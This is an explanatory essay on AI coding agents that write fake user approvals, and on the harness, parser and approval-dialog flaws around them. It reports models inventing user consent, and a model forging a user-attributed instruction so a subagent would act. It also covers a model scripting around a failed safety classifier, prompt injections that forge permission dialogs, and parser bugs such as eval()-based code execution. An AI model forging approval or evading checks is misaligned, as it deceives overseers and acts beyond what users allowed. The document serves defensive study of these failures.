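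These reports are all anecdotes. People posted when they noticed something odd, and nobody counted the sessions in which nothing happened. Dwyer saw the behaviour several times in one day and then not again for months. It may be more common than the reports suggest because, as Dwyer points out, people may notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad.

### What Anthropic has published

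Anthropic has acknowledged the behaviour in a single line of Claude Code's release notes. Notices about background tasks now include a statement that no human input has occurred, which prevents "fabricated in-transcript approvals from being acted on". This fits the case from March, where a notice came between Claude's question and the invented answer. The harness normally waits for the user after a question, but a notice restarts the model before the user has replied, when a reply is the most natural thing to come next. This is a plausible explanation for the invented approvals, but Anthropic doesn't give a cause in the release note.

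Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 comes closest to a measurement, reporting on the company's monitoring of its internal use. In one case, which closely resembles what Young saw, the model was counting consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the counter.

Anthropic puts this case in a group of erratic behaviours that occurred in less than 0.001% of monitored completions (single responses from the model). A separate group, in which the model worked around safety checks and sometimes overstated what the user wanted, made up less than 0.01%. Both groups include other behaviour, so neither figure is a rate for self-authored turns. The figures also come from a newer model than the ones Dwyer and Young used, and from automated monitoring that may miss cases.

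The system card adds that the model "hallucinates inputs" less often than earlier ones. Hallucinated inputs include more than invented user messages. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, lists two tests for them. Mythos Preview scored 93.8% when the prompt lacked necessary context and 84.8% when the model lacked a necessary capability, compared with previous bests of 80.8% and 61.8%. Models before it had often written out fake tool calls and their results, as if a database had really run them. Inventing a tool's result and inventing a user's answer may have the same cause, but these scores don't show how often a model invents a user's answer.

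### Why it might happen

Dwyer originally thought the harness was at fault, labeling some of the model's internal messages as the user's. If so, the model reads its input correctly when it attributes the order to the user.

Harnesses do make mistakes of this kind. Another release note for Claude Code describes a bug that treated messages from scheduled tasks and other online services as keyboard input. Before the fix, such a message could approve a pending action in auto mode. Anthropic explains that in this mode, automated classifiers take over approvals from the user. Harness bugs can also be hard to find. Several code reviews and tests missed a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, and two unrelated experiments made it difficult for Anthropic to reproduce.

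But a wrong label can't explain why the model wrote "Please deploy". In the March transcript, the invented reply also has the same symbol beside it as the model's messages, not the one beside the user's typed text. This is weak evidence, since the screen may not match what the model received. Dwyer later reported doubts about the theory too, because people had described similar problems with other models and interfaces, including ChatGPT's website.

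A second theory is that the model writes ordinary text that looks like a user message. "Human:" is then part of the assistant message's text, so no stop token ends the response there.

Language models train on written dialogue, which includes both sides of a conversation. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) describes a way to test how well a chat model writes the user's side. Researchers give the model a question and an answer, add the marker that opens a user message, and check whether the model's continuation responds to the answer. Because the marker is already there, the test doesn't measure how often the model starts a user message unprompted.

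This theory also explains why the model then obeys the text. Ye and colleagues found that models identify roles partly by style, and Edelman and colleagues found that models mistake imitation markers for real ones. Their attacks mostly placed the misleading text in tool results or user messages. A model would plausibly make the same mistake about text in its own messages, but these experiments don't establish that.

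In the best-documented case, both the harness and the model were at fault. *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript*, a bug report from May 2026, describes Claude Opus 4.7 running in Cursor, another coding tool. The agent had offered its user options A, B and C. A message that the user hadn't sent then appeared, choosing B. It included the word "Human:", the date and time, and the tags that Cursor puts around a user's request. The agent responded as if the user had sent it.

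Cursor's staff confirmed two bugs. The software sometimes sent the model a message saying that its last response had been interrupted and that it should continue, even though the response was complete. The model also copied the labels and tags from its prompt into its output. Cursor hadn't escaped those tags, so the copies could look like a real user message. Together, the bugs created a loop that used up part of the customer's quota. Cursor later said that it had made the false interruption messages much less common but was still working on the fake user messages.

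A third theory is that models lose track of roles in long conversations. Dwyer's update mentions that the problem seems to appear as a conversation nears the limit of what the model can read at once. Young's monitoring loops may also have produced long conversations. But long sessions would produce more cases even if length made no difference. If every completion has the same chance p of containing an invented message, the chance of at least one in n completions is

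1 − (1 − p)^n

If p were 0.01%, a value made up for illustration, the chance of at least one occurrence would be about 0.1% in a session of 10 completions and 9.5% in a session of 1,000. None of these reports includes a measurement of whether p itself rises as the conversation grows, which would be needed to show that length matters.

Missing reasoning might make any of these problems worse. A post published alongside Young's points out that many systems, not just Google's, delete private reasoning from earlier turns. If that happened after Claude wrote "Please deploy", the words would remain without the reasoning that led to them. Anthropic's newer models keep their reasoning by default, though an informal test suggested that Claude Code still discarded it. The test relied partly on asking Claude what it could see, and its author wanted better evidence.

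### Invented permission

One person who replied to Young worried that invented messages could become a way around instructions. Suppose a model must obey its user but can finish a task only by skipping a test. If it invents a message in which the user allows this, it can skip the test without appearing to disobey.

Some instructions may add to the pressure to invent a user's approval. Milco's *Proceed Without Asking* quotes a passage that Claude Code produced from its system prompt. The passage told the agent that the user wasn't watching and that asking "Shall I…?" would "block the work". If the agent also needs approval, writing the user's "yes" itself would let it continue without asking.

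This explanation of the cases Dwyer and Young reported is speculative. "That's enough, thanks!" ended a task the agent hadn't finished, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A simpler explanation is that an answer is likely to follow a question. Researchers could test the theory by giving a model the same task with and without an approval requirement. If the model invented approvals more often when it needed one, that would support the theory.

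Two cases in Anthropic's system card fit the worry better. In one, Fable 5.1 required the user's explicit approval to delete a job that was using computing power its experiment needed. It quoted the user as asking it to bypass the limit on deletions. The user had sent an approval message after the model mentioned the deletion, but had never written the quoted words.

In the other, the user had told Fable 5.1 to "post" a code review. The model passed this on to a *subagent*, a second agent it had started to do part of the work, and the subagent refused to act without a direct order from the user. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a message that it attributed to the user by name. The message said that the user had written the review and that the subagent shouldn't ask for confirmation again. Auto mode blocked the command.

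Fable 5.1 doesn't seem to have confused itself with the user here. According to its private reasoning, the first subagent had refused because another agent's message isn't consent, and a new subagent might treat its opening prompt as the user's instruction. Teaching a model to recognise its own text wouldn't prevent this, because Fable 5.1 had already recognised the text as its own.

### Summaries, memory and other agents

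The refused code review shows how a model's output can gain authority when it leaves the conversation and reappears elsewhere. When an agent messages a running subagent, the message arrives as one from another agent, but when it starts a new subagent, its prompt appears where a user's request normally would. The new subagent can't see the original conversation, so it can't check who wrote its prompt.

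Agents can also send messages to sessions that already exist. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Code (2026) describes a limit on how many messages a desktop session can send to the user's other sessions before it must wait for the user to type again. In November, Anthropic raised this limit from 10 to 20. The limit stops agents from prompting one another indefinitely, but it doesn't prevent them from sending false messages.

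Summaries can remove evidence of who wrote a message, even when nobody intends to deceive. If the inbox assistant writes "Yes, send it" in the user's voice, the full conversation still shows the sentence under the assistant label, but a summary might say only that the user approved the reply. Once the summary replaces the conversation, the model can no longer check that label. This can happen while the user is away. Anthropic explains that, since October 2026, some versions of Claude Code summarise very long conversations that the user has left idle, and may use the summary when the user returns.

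The mistake can persist into later sessions if the model writes it to a file. In the case from March, the invented message asked for a change to CLAUDE.md. If the user hadn't interrupted, a later session could have read the invented preference as a standing instruction, with no sign of where it came from. Anthropic describes a related case with a near-final version of Fable 5.1, though the model didn't invent a user message. When the classifier behind auto mode stopped working, the model wrote a script to get around such failures and saved it as a *skill*, a file of instructions for future sessions.

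Claude can also add text to the user's turn through mods, small extensions to Claude Code that it can write itself. In auto mode, these turn on without the user's approval. A mod can attach text to a prompt when the user submits it. According to Anthropic, this text has stayed in the user's turn since November 2026 instead of being sent as a system message. That gives the text less authority, but it also means that the user may not have typed everything labeled as theirs.

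### Keeping a record of approval

Software can avoid these problems by checking for approval in a separate record, never in the conversation. The harness records an event when the user clicks a button or types an answer, and checks for that event before it runs the action. If the inbox assistant writes "the user approved this" when the user has not, the harness does not run the action, because the record contains no such event.

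Willison (2026) built this into an agent for Datasette, a database tool. When the agent needs an answer from the user, it pauses. The software shows the question as a form and stores it in a database, so the question isn't lost if the server restarts. Once the user answers, the tool runs again from the beginning with the stored answer. Developers should therefore have the tool ask its question before it changes anything, or the change may happen twice. Before the software saves a database query, the agent must show the user the full query, its proposed name and who will be able to see it, and the user must click "Yes".

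Anthropic has made similar changes to Claude Code. The harness now classifies messages from scheduled tasks as notifications, which can't approve an action in auto mode. This is a stronger protection than a sentence saying that no human has replied, because the sentence works only if it affects what the model does. In some cloud sessions, Anthropic also stopped developers' scripts from replacing a user's answer to a question before Claude reads it.

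A coding agent can often edit files on the computer where it runs, so the record of its session needs protection. An agent that could edit this record could add an approval the user never gave. Claude Code's release notes mention a rule in auto mode that blocks tampering with the files that store this record.

A record of approvals helps only when an action requires approval. It wouldn't have stopped Dwyer's agent from publishing the article, because Dwyer had turned the prompts off. It also wouldn't have made the agent resume the flight search, because an agent doesn't need permission to stop. Young's agent might not have needed approval for the changes it made to its monitoring either.

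### Signed reasoning

A provider can also check whether text that a harness sends back came from the model. The usual method is a *signature*, a code that the provider computes from the text with a secret key. The harness stores the text and the signature together. If anyone changes the text, the signature no longer matches, and without the key they can't make a new one.

Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes a check of this kind for the private reasoning of its newer models. The API returns this reasoning in blocks, which the developer sends back with the next request. Anthropic ties each block to the model that produced it and to everything before it, including the system instructions, tool list and earlier messages. Blocks from some models also work only in the account that produced them or a linked one. If any earlier content changes, the block fails the check, and the API either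 rejects the request or drops the block and lets Claude continue without it, depending on the developer's settings.

Checking that the conversation before a block of reasoning hasn't changed can expose some harness errors. Suppose an inbox assistant writes "Yes, send it" in an assistant message and later produces a block of reasoning. If a bug then moves the sentence into a user message, the block fails the check because the sentence's label has changed. But if the harness mislabels the sentence as soon as it arrives, the check passes because the later reasoning is tied to a history that already contains the mistake.

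The check protects only the reasoning under the assistant label. Developers can still switch providers mid-conversation and send Claude another company's response as ordinary text and tool calls. The check also can't detect the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues put in user messages and web pages, because that text never arrives as a reasoning block.

Anthropic tells developers who delete injected text from a conversation to also delete every later reasoning block. A genuine block can still contain a false claim that the model read earlier or made up. If the inbox assistant wrongly states in its reasoning that the user approved the reply, the signature will still be valid, and only a record of what the user did can reveal the error.

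## When software reads the output

Before the harness can run a tool, its parser has to find the tool call in the model's output. Unlike a model, a parser follows rules that programmers can read, so they can usually trace its mistakes to particular lines of code.

### Matching text and matching tokens

vLLM, the open-source server, has different parsers for different families of models. One of the simplest is for the Hermes models, whose format Qwen2.5 also uses. The model requests a tool by writing an opening tag, the tool's name and arguments in JSON, and a closing tag. The parser searches the output for the opening tag. If it finds none, it treats the whole output as an answer to the user. If it finds one, it reads everything up to the closing tag as JSON and passes on the name and arguments as a tool call. The text before the first tag still goes to the user, but the parser drops any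 text after the call.

vLLM's Hermes parser identifies tool-call tags only by their characters. In some models these tags are special tokens, which vLLM normally deletes when it converts the output to text. The Hermes parser turns this deletion off so that it can find the tags. A tag token then becomes the same characters that the model could have spelled out in ordinary tokens, so the parser can't distinguish the two. A badly written chat template can cause the reverse problem by turning typed characters into special tokens.

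A parser can avoid this by reading the token numbers. vLLM's tool parser for gpt-oss reports an error if it receives only text. It uses OpenAI's Harmony library to split the numbers into messages, each with a channel, recipient and contents. If the recipient starts with "functions.", the message is a tool call, and the rest of the recipient is the tool's name. In *HarmonyError*, a thread on vLLM's forum, a user's log shows the library stopping because it found token 200002 instead of 200006, the token that opens a message. Spelling out the opening marker in ordinary tokens would not open a message, because those tokens have different numbers.

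Some formats have no tokens to mark where tool calls begin or end. According to vLLM's *Tool Calling*, a guide for developers, Llama 3.2 models write their calls as a list of Python functions without these markers, so the parser for this style can't handle a response that contains both text and tool calls. Developers can make vLLM enforce a tool's format while the model writes. The strictest setting guarantees that the call will parse, but the call may still not make sense.

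### Explaining a call without making one

Suppose the user asks the inbox assistant what a tool call looks like. The assistant writes an introductory sentence and then an example that would open the newest email, with tags and valid JSON. It ends by saying that this is only an example.

The Hermes parser finds the tag, reads the JSON and reports a tool call, so the harness opens the newest email. The user sees the introduction but not the example or the sentence after it. Opening an email does no harm here, but if the assistant's example had been a reply, the harness might have sent it.

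Putting the example in a code block, as models often do, wouldn't help, because the parser looks for the tag anywhere in the output. vLLM's parser for xLAM, a family of models from Salesforce, accepts JSON in a code block as a tool call even without tags.

A parser can also treat a real call as ordinary text. Suppose the assistant writes an example call with three dots in place of the arguments, then makes a real call in the same response. The dots aren't valid JSON. The Hermes parser reads all the calls together, so this one error makes it return the whole output as ordinary text, and the real call never runs.

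The result can also depend on how the application receives the response. If vLLM streams the output as the model writes it, the Hermes parser sends each tool's name as soon as the name is readable, before it can check whether the JSON is valid. The application would then receive both the broken example and the real call as tool calls.

With gpt-oss, the assistant would put its explanation in the final channel, in a message not addressed to a tool. As long as it writes the markup in ordinary tokens, the parser treats the example as part of the answer, and the user sees all of it. But if the model uses real special tokens in its example, the parser may read part of it as a second message, addressed to a tool.

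When developers know that a user wants only an explanation, they can avoid the problem by turning off tool calls for that request, which vLLM allows. They usually can't know this in advance for an inbox assistant, because the same conversation may contain both questions about tools and requests to use them.

### Control tokens in tool names

Matching token numbers didn't prevent a common failure in gpt-oss. When the model calls a tool named "bash", it should write the name, then a special token that announces the data type, then the word "json". A vLLM contributor, eous (2026), in *[Bugfix] Sanitize malformed tool call recipients in Harmony parser*, found that the model sometimes replaced the data type token with the token that introduces a channel, followed by "commentary".

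The Harmony library finds the boundaries between messages by token number, but it reads each message's header as a string. It left the stray marker in the recipient, and vLLM treated everything after "functions." as the tool's name. The harness therefore received a call to a tool named `bash<|channel|>commentary`, which failed because no such tool existed.

The proposed fix cuts the recipient off at the stray marker. According to eous, this lowered the failure rate with gpt-oss-20b from about 35% to 0%. However, eous left the test plan and results sections blank, so it isn't clear how many calls the figures cover or what the model was doing. The figures show that the fix worked for eous, but they are weak evidence of how often other people would see the error.

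Others did see it. In *Strip duplicate channel markers from message headers*, another contributor, bbrowning, reports several cases with gpt-oss-20b and says the larger gpt-oss-120b appears far less prone to the problem. Replying to eous, bbrowning added that the error often took at least ten turns with various tool calls to appear. The prompts seemed correct, so bbrowning blamed the model.

In February 2026, vLLM had still not accepted the change, and eous gave up on it and retrained gpt-oss-20b instead. eous argued that OpenAI should make its model follow its own format. Meanwhile, bbrowning proposed a change to OpenAI's library that would keep the first channel marker in a header and drop any others. One person who tried it still got errors from wrongly parsed calls.

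vLLM's current Harmony parser is more tolerant. It skips any token that the Harmony library rejects, and if the output ends partway through a message, it returns what it has as ordinary text. It also trims one kind of stray marker from recipients, the one that announces the data type, which older versions of the library could mistake for part of the name.

The same parser also ignores any message whose role is not "assistant" when it parses a complete response, and this check matters more for self-authored turns. Harmony lets gpt-oss write the header of a user or system message, but vLLM will not pass that message on as an answer or run a tool because of it.

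Repairing a malformed call means guessing what the call should have been. Separating "bash" from the marker after it is a safe guess, but a more extensive repair could turn text that was never a call into one. The parser can limit this risk by comparing the name with the tools offered in the request. vLLM does this in one of its interfaces when the "functions." prefix is missing. In another, it accepts nearly any name without the prefix, so the harness has to reject calls to tools that don't exist.

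Leaked markup can also make software miss a tool call. In *Harmony Response Format sometimes outputted when using gpt-oss-120b as an Agent*, a developer describes an agent that searched a user manual. Its first few searches worked, but when a question needed about five or more, it sometimes wrote a call that the software treated as the final answer, and the run ended. The developer found that the model had put the call in the analysis channel, which is for private reasoning, instead of the commentary channel. vLLM's tool parser checks the recipient before the channel, so it would probably have recognised the same output as a tool call.

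Other models have had similar trouble. jscaldwell55 (2025), in *[Bugfix][Model] Prevent special token leakage in KimiK2ToolParser streaming mode*, a fix that vLLM accepted in November 2025, describes tool markers from the model Kimi K2 appearing in its reasoning text. Agent frameworks that received these markers failed.

All of these were accidents, and usually a tool didn't run or an agent stopped early. They are still a drawback of letting the model write its own headers, because it can get any field wrong. The harness could have kept the channel token out of tool names by masking it while the model wrote them.

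### Arguments run as code

In July 2025, vLLM added a parser for Qwen3-Coder, a model that writes its tool arguments as text between tags. If a tool needs the number 3, the parser receives the character "3" and has to convert it. The parser, which ranpox (2025) contributed, tried several conversions depending on the type the tool expected. For types it didn't recognise, it passed the text to eval(), which runs text as Python code and returns the result.

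The parser relied on this text being simple data, such as a list of numbers, which eval() would return as a list. But if the model wrote "2 + 2", Python would do the sum and the tool would receive 4. The server would also run other Python expressions, including harmful ones.

The following month, russellb (2025) warned in *Remote code execution in the vllm tool call parser for Qwen3-Coder* that any authenticated user could run code on the server by getting the model to pass it as an argument. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2014* (2026), the flaw (CVE-2025-9141) was exploitable only if the operator had enabled tool calling and chosen this parser, and the argument's type was missing or unfamiliar. OSV lists versions 0.10.0 and 0.10.1 as affected and 0.10.1.1 as fixed.

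Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and says it would have been critical if attackers hadn't needed valid login credentials. That requirement is less reassuring for an agent that reads outside text, such as an inbox assistant, because the assistant's own software would have the credentials and a stranger's email might influence what the model wrote in a tool-call argument.

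An automated reviewer flagged the problem before release, on the day ranpox submitted the parser. It called the use of eval() a critical vulnerability and recommended leaving unrecognised values as text. A vLLM maintainer added the parser to the main code the same day, explaining that this was "to unblock model usage".

A copy of the parser on Hugging Face, *qwen3coder_tool_parser.py*, uses a better conversion, marked "safer" in a comment. It calls a Python function that accepts only written-out values, such as numbers, strings and lists, and performs no calculations. Given "2 + 2", the function reports an error and the parser keeps the text unchanged.

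A separate format for the model would not have prevented this failure. Even if the tags were genuine, the tool existed and the argument was in the right place, the server would still run the text inside the argument. JSON would have helped a little because it distinguishes numbers, strings and lists, so the parser has less to infer. But passing a JSON string to eval() would be just as dangerous. An intent syntax, too, is safe only if the software that reads a request treats the values in it as data.

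### A reserved key in saved data

Sharing a format led directly to a flaw in how LangChain, a framework for building agents, saved program objects such as messages and prompt templates. Agents often need to save these objects and load them later. LangChain saves each one as a *dictionary*, a set of named fields, and uses one reserved field name, or key, to mark it as a LangChain object. When the loading function finds this key, it rebuilds the object that the dictionary describes. It returns dictionaries without the key as plain data.

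The model's output can end up in the same saved data. Cyata (2025), the security company that found the flaw, points to fields that hold extra details about a model's response. A prompt injection can influence these fields, and LangChain saves and reloads them during routine work such as streaming events and keeping a message history.

Until December 2025, the saving function had no special handling for plain data that contained the reserved key. Suppose an inbox assistant's harness saved a message along with some details from the model, and one of those details was a dictionary with that key. At that point LangChain could still distinguish the dictionary from its own objects, but it saved both in the same form, so the loading function couldn't tell them apart. According to NVD, the US government's database of software flaws, LangChain treated the data as a legitimate object.

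An attacker could therefore influence which objects LangChain built. The loading function accepted only types on an approved list, and most of these were harmless to build. But Cyata found one that sent a network request as soon as it was built. By default, the loading function could also fill in secrets, such as access keys, from the server's environment. An attacker could combine these features to obtain a secret without seeing the model's response. Cyata also found that an attacker might be able to run code if the application later used a restored template, but it did not find a way to do so through loading alone.

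The approved list limited which objects LangChain would build, but it couldn't show who had requested them. Such a list is useful only if everything on it is safe for an untrusted source to request.

The flaw, CVE-2025-68664, received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. The US standards agency NIST later assessed it separately for the National Vulnerability Database, and its ratings give a score of 8.2. NIST rated the risk to confidential data as high and the risk of unauthorised changes as low.

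LangChain fixed the flaw by escaping the reserved key. If a plain dictionary contains the key, the saving function now wraps that dictionary in another one. The loading function can detect the wrapper and return the contents without building an object. Data that already resembles a wrapper needs escaping too, because the loading function could otherwise treat it as a wrapper that LangChain added.

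LangChain fixed the flaw in versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5, less than three weeks after Cyata reported it on 4 December. It also stopped loading secrets from the environment by default. The framework's JavaScript version had a closely related flaw.

The missing step had gone unnoticed for two and a half years. Cyata's researcher was examining the loading function, where the damage would occur, but the step belonged in the saving function. Auditors find it easier to spot a dangerous line of code than to notice that a necessary one is missing.

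This is the clearest case of a shared format among the three failures. LangChain's own objects and data shaped by the model used the same notation, and the program that read them treated anything in that notation as trusted. The failure resembles role spoofing, except that the data contains the reserved key instead of a role marker, and an ordinary program reads it instead of the model.

Escaping works better for LangChain's loading function than for a model, which may follow imitation markers even when they appear as ordinary text. The function follows a fixed rule, so properly escaped data cannot make it build an object.

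This protection covers only data that went through the corrected saving function. Anyone who can supply a saved file directly can leave out the wrapper, so Cyata advises developers not to load secrets from the environment unless they trust the saved data. If a harness saves users' approvals in the same file as the model's output and recognises them by a reserved field, it has to escape that field in the same way.

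## When a person or another model approves the action

The value of a record of approvals depends on what the approvers were asked. Before the inbox assistant sends a reply, the harness can pause and show a dialog that describes the action, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The dialog works like a system message addressed to the approver instead of the model. The approver assumes that trusted software wrote it because it appears in the software's frame with the software's buttons.

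In many agents, though, the model writes some of the text in the approval prompt. If that text describes one action and the harness runs another, the user really did click to approve, unlike when the model invents an approval, but they never agreed to the action that ran.

### Misleading dialogs

In 2025, the security company Checkmarx showed that outsiders can influence the text of an approval request. *Bypassing AI Agent Defenses With Lies-In-The-Loop* describes a prompt injection that made Claude Code show a misleading permission dialog. The dialog contained the dangerous command, but harmless-looking text pushed it out of view. Every developer who tried the test approved the command. Checkmarx doesn't say how many there were, so the result shows that such attacks can work but not how often. A follow-up, *Turning AI Safeguards Into Weapons with HITL Dialog Forging*, adds that an outsider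 could also change the one-line summary that Claude Code displayed with a command.

Anthropic did not consider this a vulnerability, because the user still had to approve the command and was responsible for reading the whole prompt. Microsoft also declined to classify a related weakness in its Copilot Chat as a vulnerability.

Reading an approval request carefully does not always protect the user. *GhostApproval*, which the security company Wiz published in July 2026, covers six coding assistants that followed *symbolic links*, file names that point to a different file. Several asked permission to edit a harmless-looking file, but the edit changed a sensitive file elsewhere on the computer. Claude Code had identified the real target in its private reasoning, yet its dialog showed only the harmless-looking name. Two other assistants saved the edit before the user answered, so the user could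 only undo it.

Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed the problem. Anthropic rejected the report at first, then told Wiz that it had added a warning about such links nine days before receiving it. (The version of Claude Code that Wiz lists is newer than the one Anthropic says introduced the warning.)

These dialogs showed the file name from the request but not the file it pointed to, even when the model had noticed the real target. This did not depend on a false description from the model. Software that builds a dialog therefore has to work out what the action will do and show that to the user.

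### What an approval has to guarantee

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) propose in *Approve What, Exactly?* that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent cannot produce the approval and the approval commits to exactly the action that runs.

The requirement of independence comes from two-factor login, which might combine a password with a code from a phone. If a victim types both into the same fake website, the attacker gets both, so the code adds no protection. The requirement of an exact match comes from European payment rules, under which the code for an online payment is valid only for the amount and payee that the customer saw.

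A question in the agent's own chat meets neither requirement. The agent writes the question, anyone who can post in the chat can answer it, and a "yes" does not specify which tool call it covers. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports what went wrong when twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to break agents that had email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of their own virtual machines.

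One researcher, who was not the agent's owner, asked it to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email setup and asked twice for confirmation, which the researcher gave both times. The agent then wiped the setup, and its owner had to reinstall it. The email remained on the provider's server.

In another attack, a researcher changed their Discord display name to the owner's, and the agent detected that the user ID was wrong. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the same name, the agent treated the researcher as the owner and deleted its memory and configuration files on request.

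Two other agents correctly rejected an email claiming that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked the claim by messaging the owner's Discord account, which an impostor would also have controlled. Shapira and colleagues chose which cases to document, so these cases don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

Moving the approval question to a separate card, such as a notification on the user's phone, stops the agent from answering it. But if the agent still writes the card's text, the user approves the agent's description of the action, not the action itself. The remaining option is for trusted software to build the card from the tool call and then run that same call.

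### From the tool call to the card

Kodathala and colleagues built a system called ASU that works this way. The agent sends each tool call to a *gateway*, a program on a separate machine that the agent can't control. The gateway rewrites the call in a standard form that includes the tool, every argument and every recipient. It then computes the form's *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the call changes. It stores the call and gives the agent only a reference number.

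The user's phone displays a card that the gateway has built from the stored call. If the user approves, the phone signs the value

c = H(tag, h, id, n, g)

with a private key that never leaves the phone. H is the hash function, tag is a fixed label for this kind of approval, h is the hash of the call, id is the reference number and n is a random number that the gateway uses only once. If the user also ticks a box to allow similar actions, g is the hash of that wider permission. Otherwise it is empty.

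When the agent sends a request to proceed, the gateway checks the signature and runs the stored call once. If the request contains different arguments, the hashes don't match and the gateway runs nothing.

A computer-checked proof shows that the gateway never runs a call the user hasn't approved, if three assumptions hold. The first is that the user decides from the card and not from any explanation the agent adds. The second is that only the user can register the phone. The third is that the page on the phone shows the card that matches c, the value it asks the phone to sign, because the part of the phone that signs c doesn't display it.

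In simulations where an approval covered a whole session, attackers who replaced the arguments after approval or reused an old approval succeeded every time. The same attacks never succeeded against ASU, which ties each approval to a single call.

Many developers don't have this protection by default. Kodathala and colleagues could test it in eight approval mechanisms from existing agent frameworks. Three kept the approved action fixed, and a fourth did so only partly. In the other four, something other than the approver could change the action after approval. Developers can close some of these gaps by storing approvals carefully.

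### A hidden recipient

In the team's main example, a user asks an agent to email a report to their boss. The agent, which an attacker controls, prepares the email but adds a blind copy to the attacker's address. It describes the action as sending the report to the boss with the subject "Weekly report". That description is true but leaves out the blind copy.

The trusted card has both addresses in its title and a warning that there are two recipients. Below that, it lists every argument in the call, including the blind copy. The agent's description appears at the bottom, in a box marked as untrusted.

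Kodathala and colleagues showed both versions to 15 current language models acting as approvers. All 15 approved the email when they saw only the agent's description and refused it when they saw the card. One model approved the description because it matched the user's request "exactly", then refused the card because the user had never asked for the second recipient.

The same models judged 22 other attacks and 11 harmless *near misses*, such as a large payment that the user had requested. Overall, they caught 30% of the attacks when judging from the agent's description and 98% when judging from the trusted card. The worst model improved from 13% to 90%.

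Much of this gap is unsurprising, because an approver can't object to something the description leaves out. The tests included an attack and a harmless request with identical descriptions. The models caught none of the hidden recipients from the description and all of them from the card. But the description alone was enough for them to catch 96% of the fake web addresses that used lookalike letters, because the agent repeated the address in its text. With the card, the models' lowest catch rate was 88%, for attacks that openly used a plausible but wrong value, such as an account number with two digits swapped.

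The models also refused 16% of the near misses when shown the card, but none when shown the description. Most of these refusals came from a flaw in the test, which used placeholders instead of real message text. The models objected to sending a placeholder in place of the report. Without those refusals, the rate would have been about 2%. A real system could have a similar problem if its card showed an attachment or a long message in a form the approver didn't recognise.

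### When the agent lies

In another experiment, the team replayed 609 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's task from AgentDojo. The agent described the action the user wanted while requesting the one the attacker wanted. Two simple programs served as approvers. One compared whatever it was shown with the user's task, and the other relied on the agent's text whenever it was on the screen. The table shows how often the attack succeeded.

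| What the approver gets | Approver compares with the task | Approver believes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Card with the agent's description | 54% | 54% |
| One-time code to enter | 54% | 54% |
| Payee and amount only | 5% | 18% |
| Trusted card with the agent's explanation | 3% | 54% |
| Trusted card without the explanation | 3% | 5% |

For an approver who compares the request with the task, the trusted card reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 54% to 3%. The attacks that still succeeded used actions that the gateway's rules allowed without approval, such as fetching a web page.

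But the card didn't protect an approver who believed the agent's explanation, even though the correct details were on the same screen. The safest design therefore leaves the explanation out. Removing it changed at most two of 34 decisions for any of the 15 language models. These models seem to have relied on the trusted part of the card, but the experiment can't show whether people would.

### What made little difference

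Using a second device made no measurable difference. The team compared ASU with a version that showed the same card on the agent's own computer and required no signature. The results matched in every AgentDojo test and in 137 of 140 other comparisons. The other three differed because only ASU let users allow similar actions.

The phone may still be useful, because no simulated attacker took control of the computer's display, which is the attack a phone should stop. A phone's signature also lets someone else check later what the user approved.

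*Flooding*, in which the agent sends one request after another until the approver makes a mistake, always succeeded when the gateway had no limits. ASU allowed only one open request at a time and locked the agent out after three refusals, but flooding still worked 45% to 60% of the time. Each request is another chance for an error. For example, an approver who wrongly accepts one bad request in five has a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of accepting at least one of three. None of the seven existing approval mechanisms where the team could test flooding limited the number of requests.

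None of these experiments used human subjects. Every approver was either a language model or a program with error rates the researchers assumed. The flooding figures depend heavily on those assumptions, and the 98% catch rate applies only to models.

### How carefully people read

The best evidence about people comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic hired 1,053 software testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

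The testers were in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also published these results to explain why it was making the automated check its default. Still, the results show that an accurate trusted card is useful only if someone reads it, since most testers approved the dangerous command even though it was in the prompt.

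People may give larger decisions more attention. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents. This doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, because a user may reject a plan just to improve it.

### Actions that are hard to describe

An email is easy to show on an approval card because it has a recipient, a subject and a body. Coding agents often run shell commands, which are text instructions to the operating system. These are harder to show because a short command can start a long program. Weng (2026) tried to build trusted descriptions of such commands in *What You Approve Is What Executes*. The prototype ignores the agent's description of a command, works out what it can about the effects and flags anything it can't explain as uninspectable.

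Weng tested the prototype on 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary system tools, and 10% passed without a warning. But it also marked 87% of 28,798 normal commands as uninspectable. If users had to approve nearly every command, they would probably stop reading the prompts, as Anthropic's testers seem to have done. Trusting more tools would mean fewer prompts but would let more misuse through. Requests with a fixed set of fields would avoid much of this problem, because each field would specify what its value was for.

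Weng's prototype also assumes that the agent can't bypass the check or draw over the dialog. A real system would have to guarantee both.

### What a model approver should see

When a second model approves actions, developers must decide how much of the first model's text the second model should see. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the approver sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's messages or the results of its tools. The agent therefore can't use its messages to persuade the approver that an action is safe, and a stranger's email can't reach the approver through a tool result. If the inbox assistant wrote that the user had approved a reply, the approver would not see the claim.

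If the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, an approver that can't see tool results can't tell whether the agent found the job's name in one or made it up. Anthropic accepted this limitation to make the approver harder to manipulate through prompt injection. The approver also did worse in tests when it saw the agent's messages and tool results. Kodathala and colleagues found that the agent's explanation did no harm, but they showed their models one short explanation in a box marked as untrusted. A long transcript gives the agent's account more chances to influence the decision.

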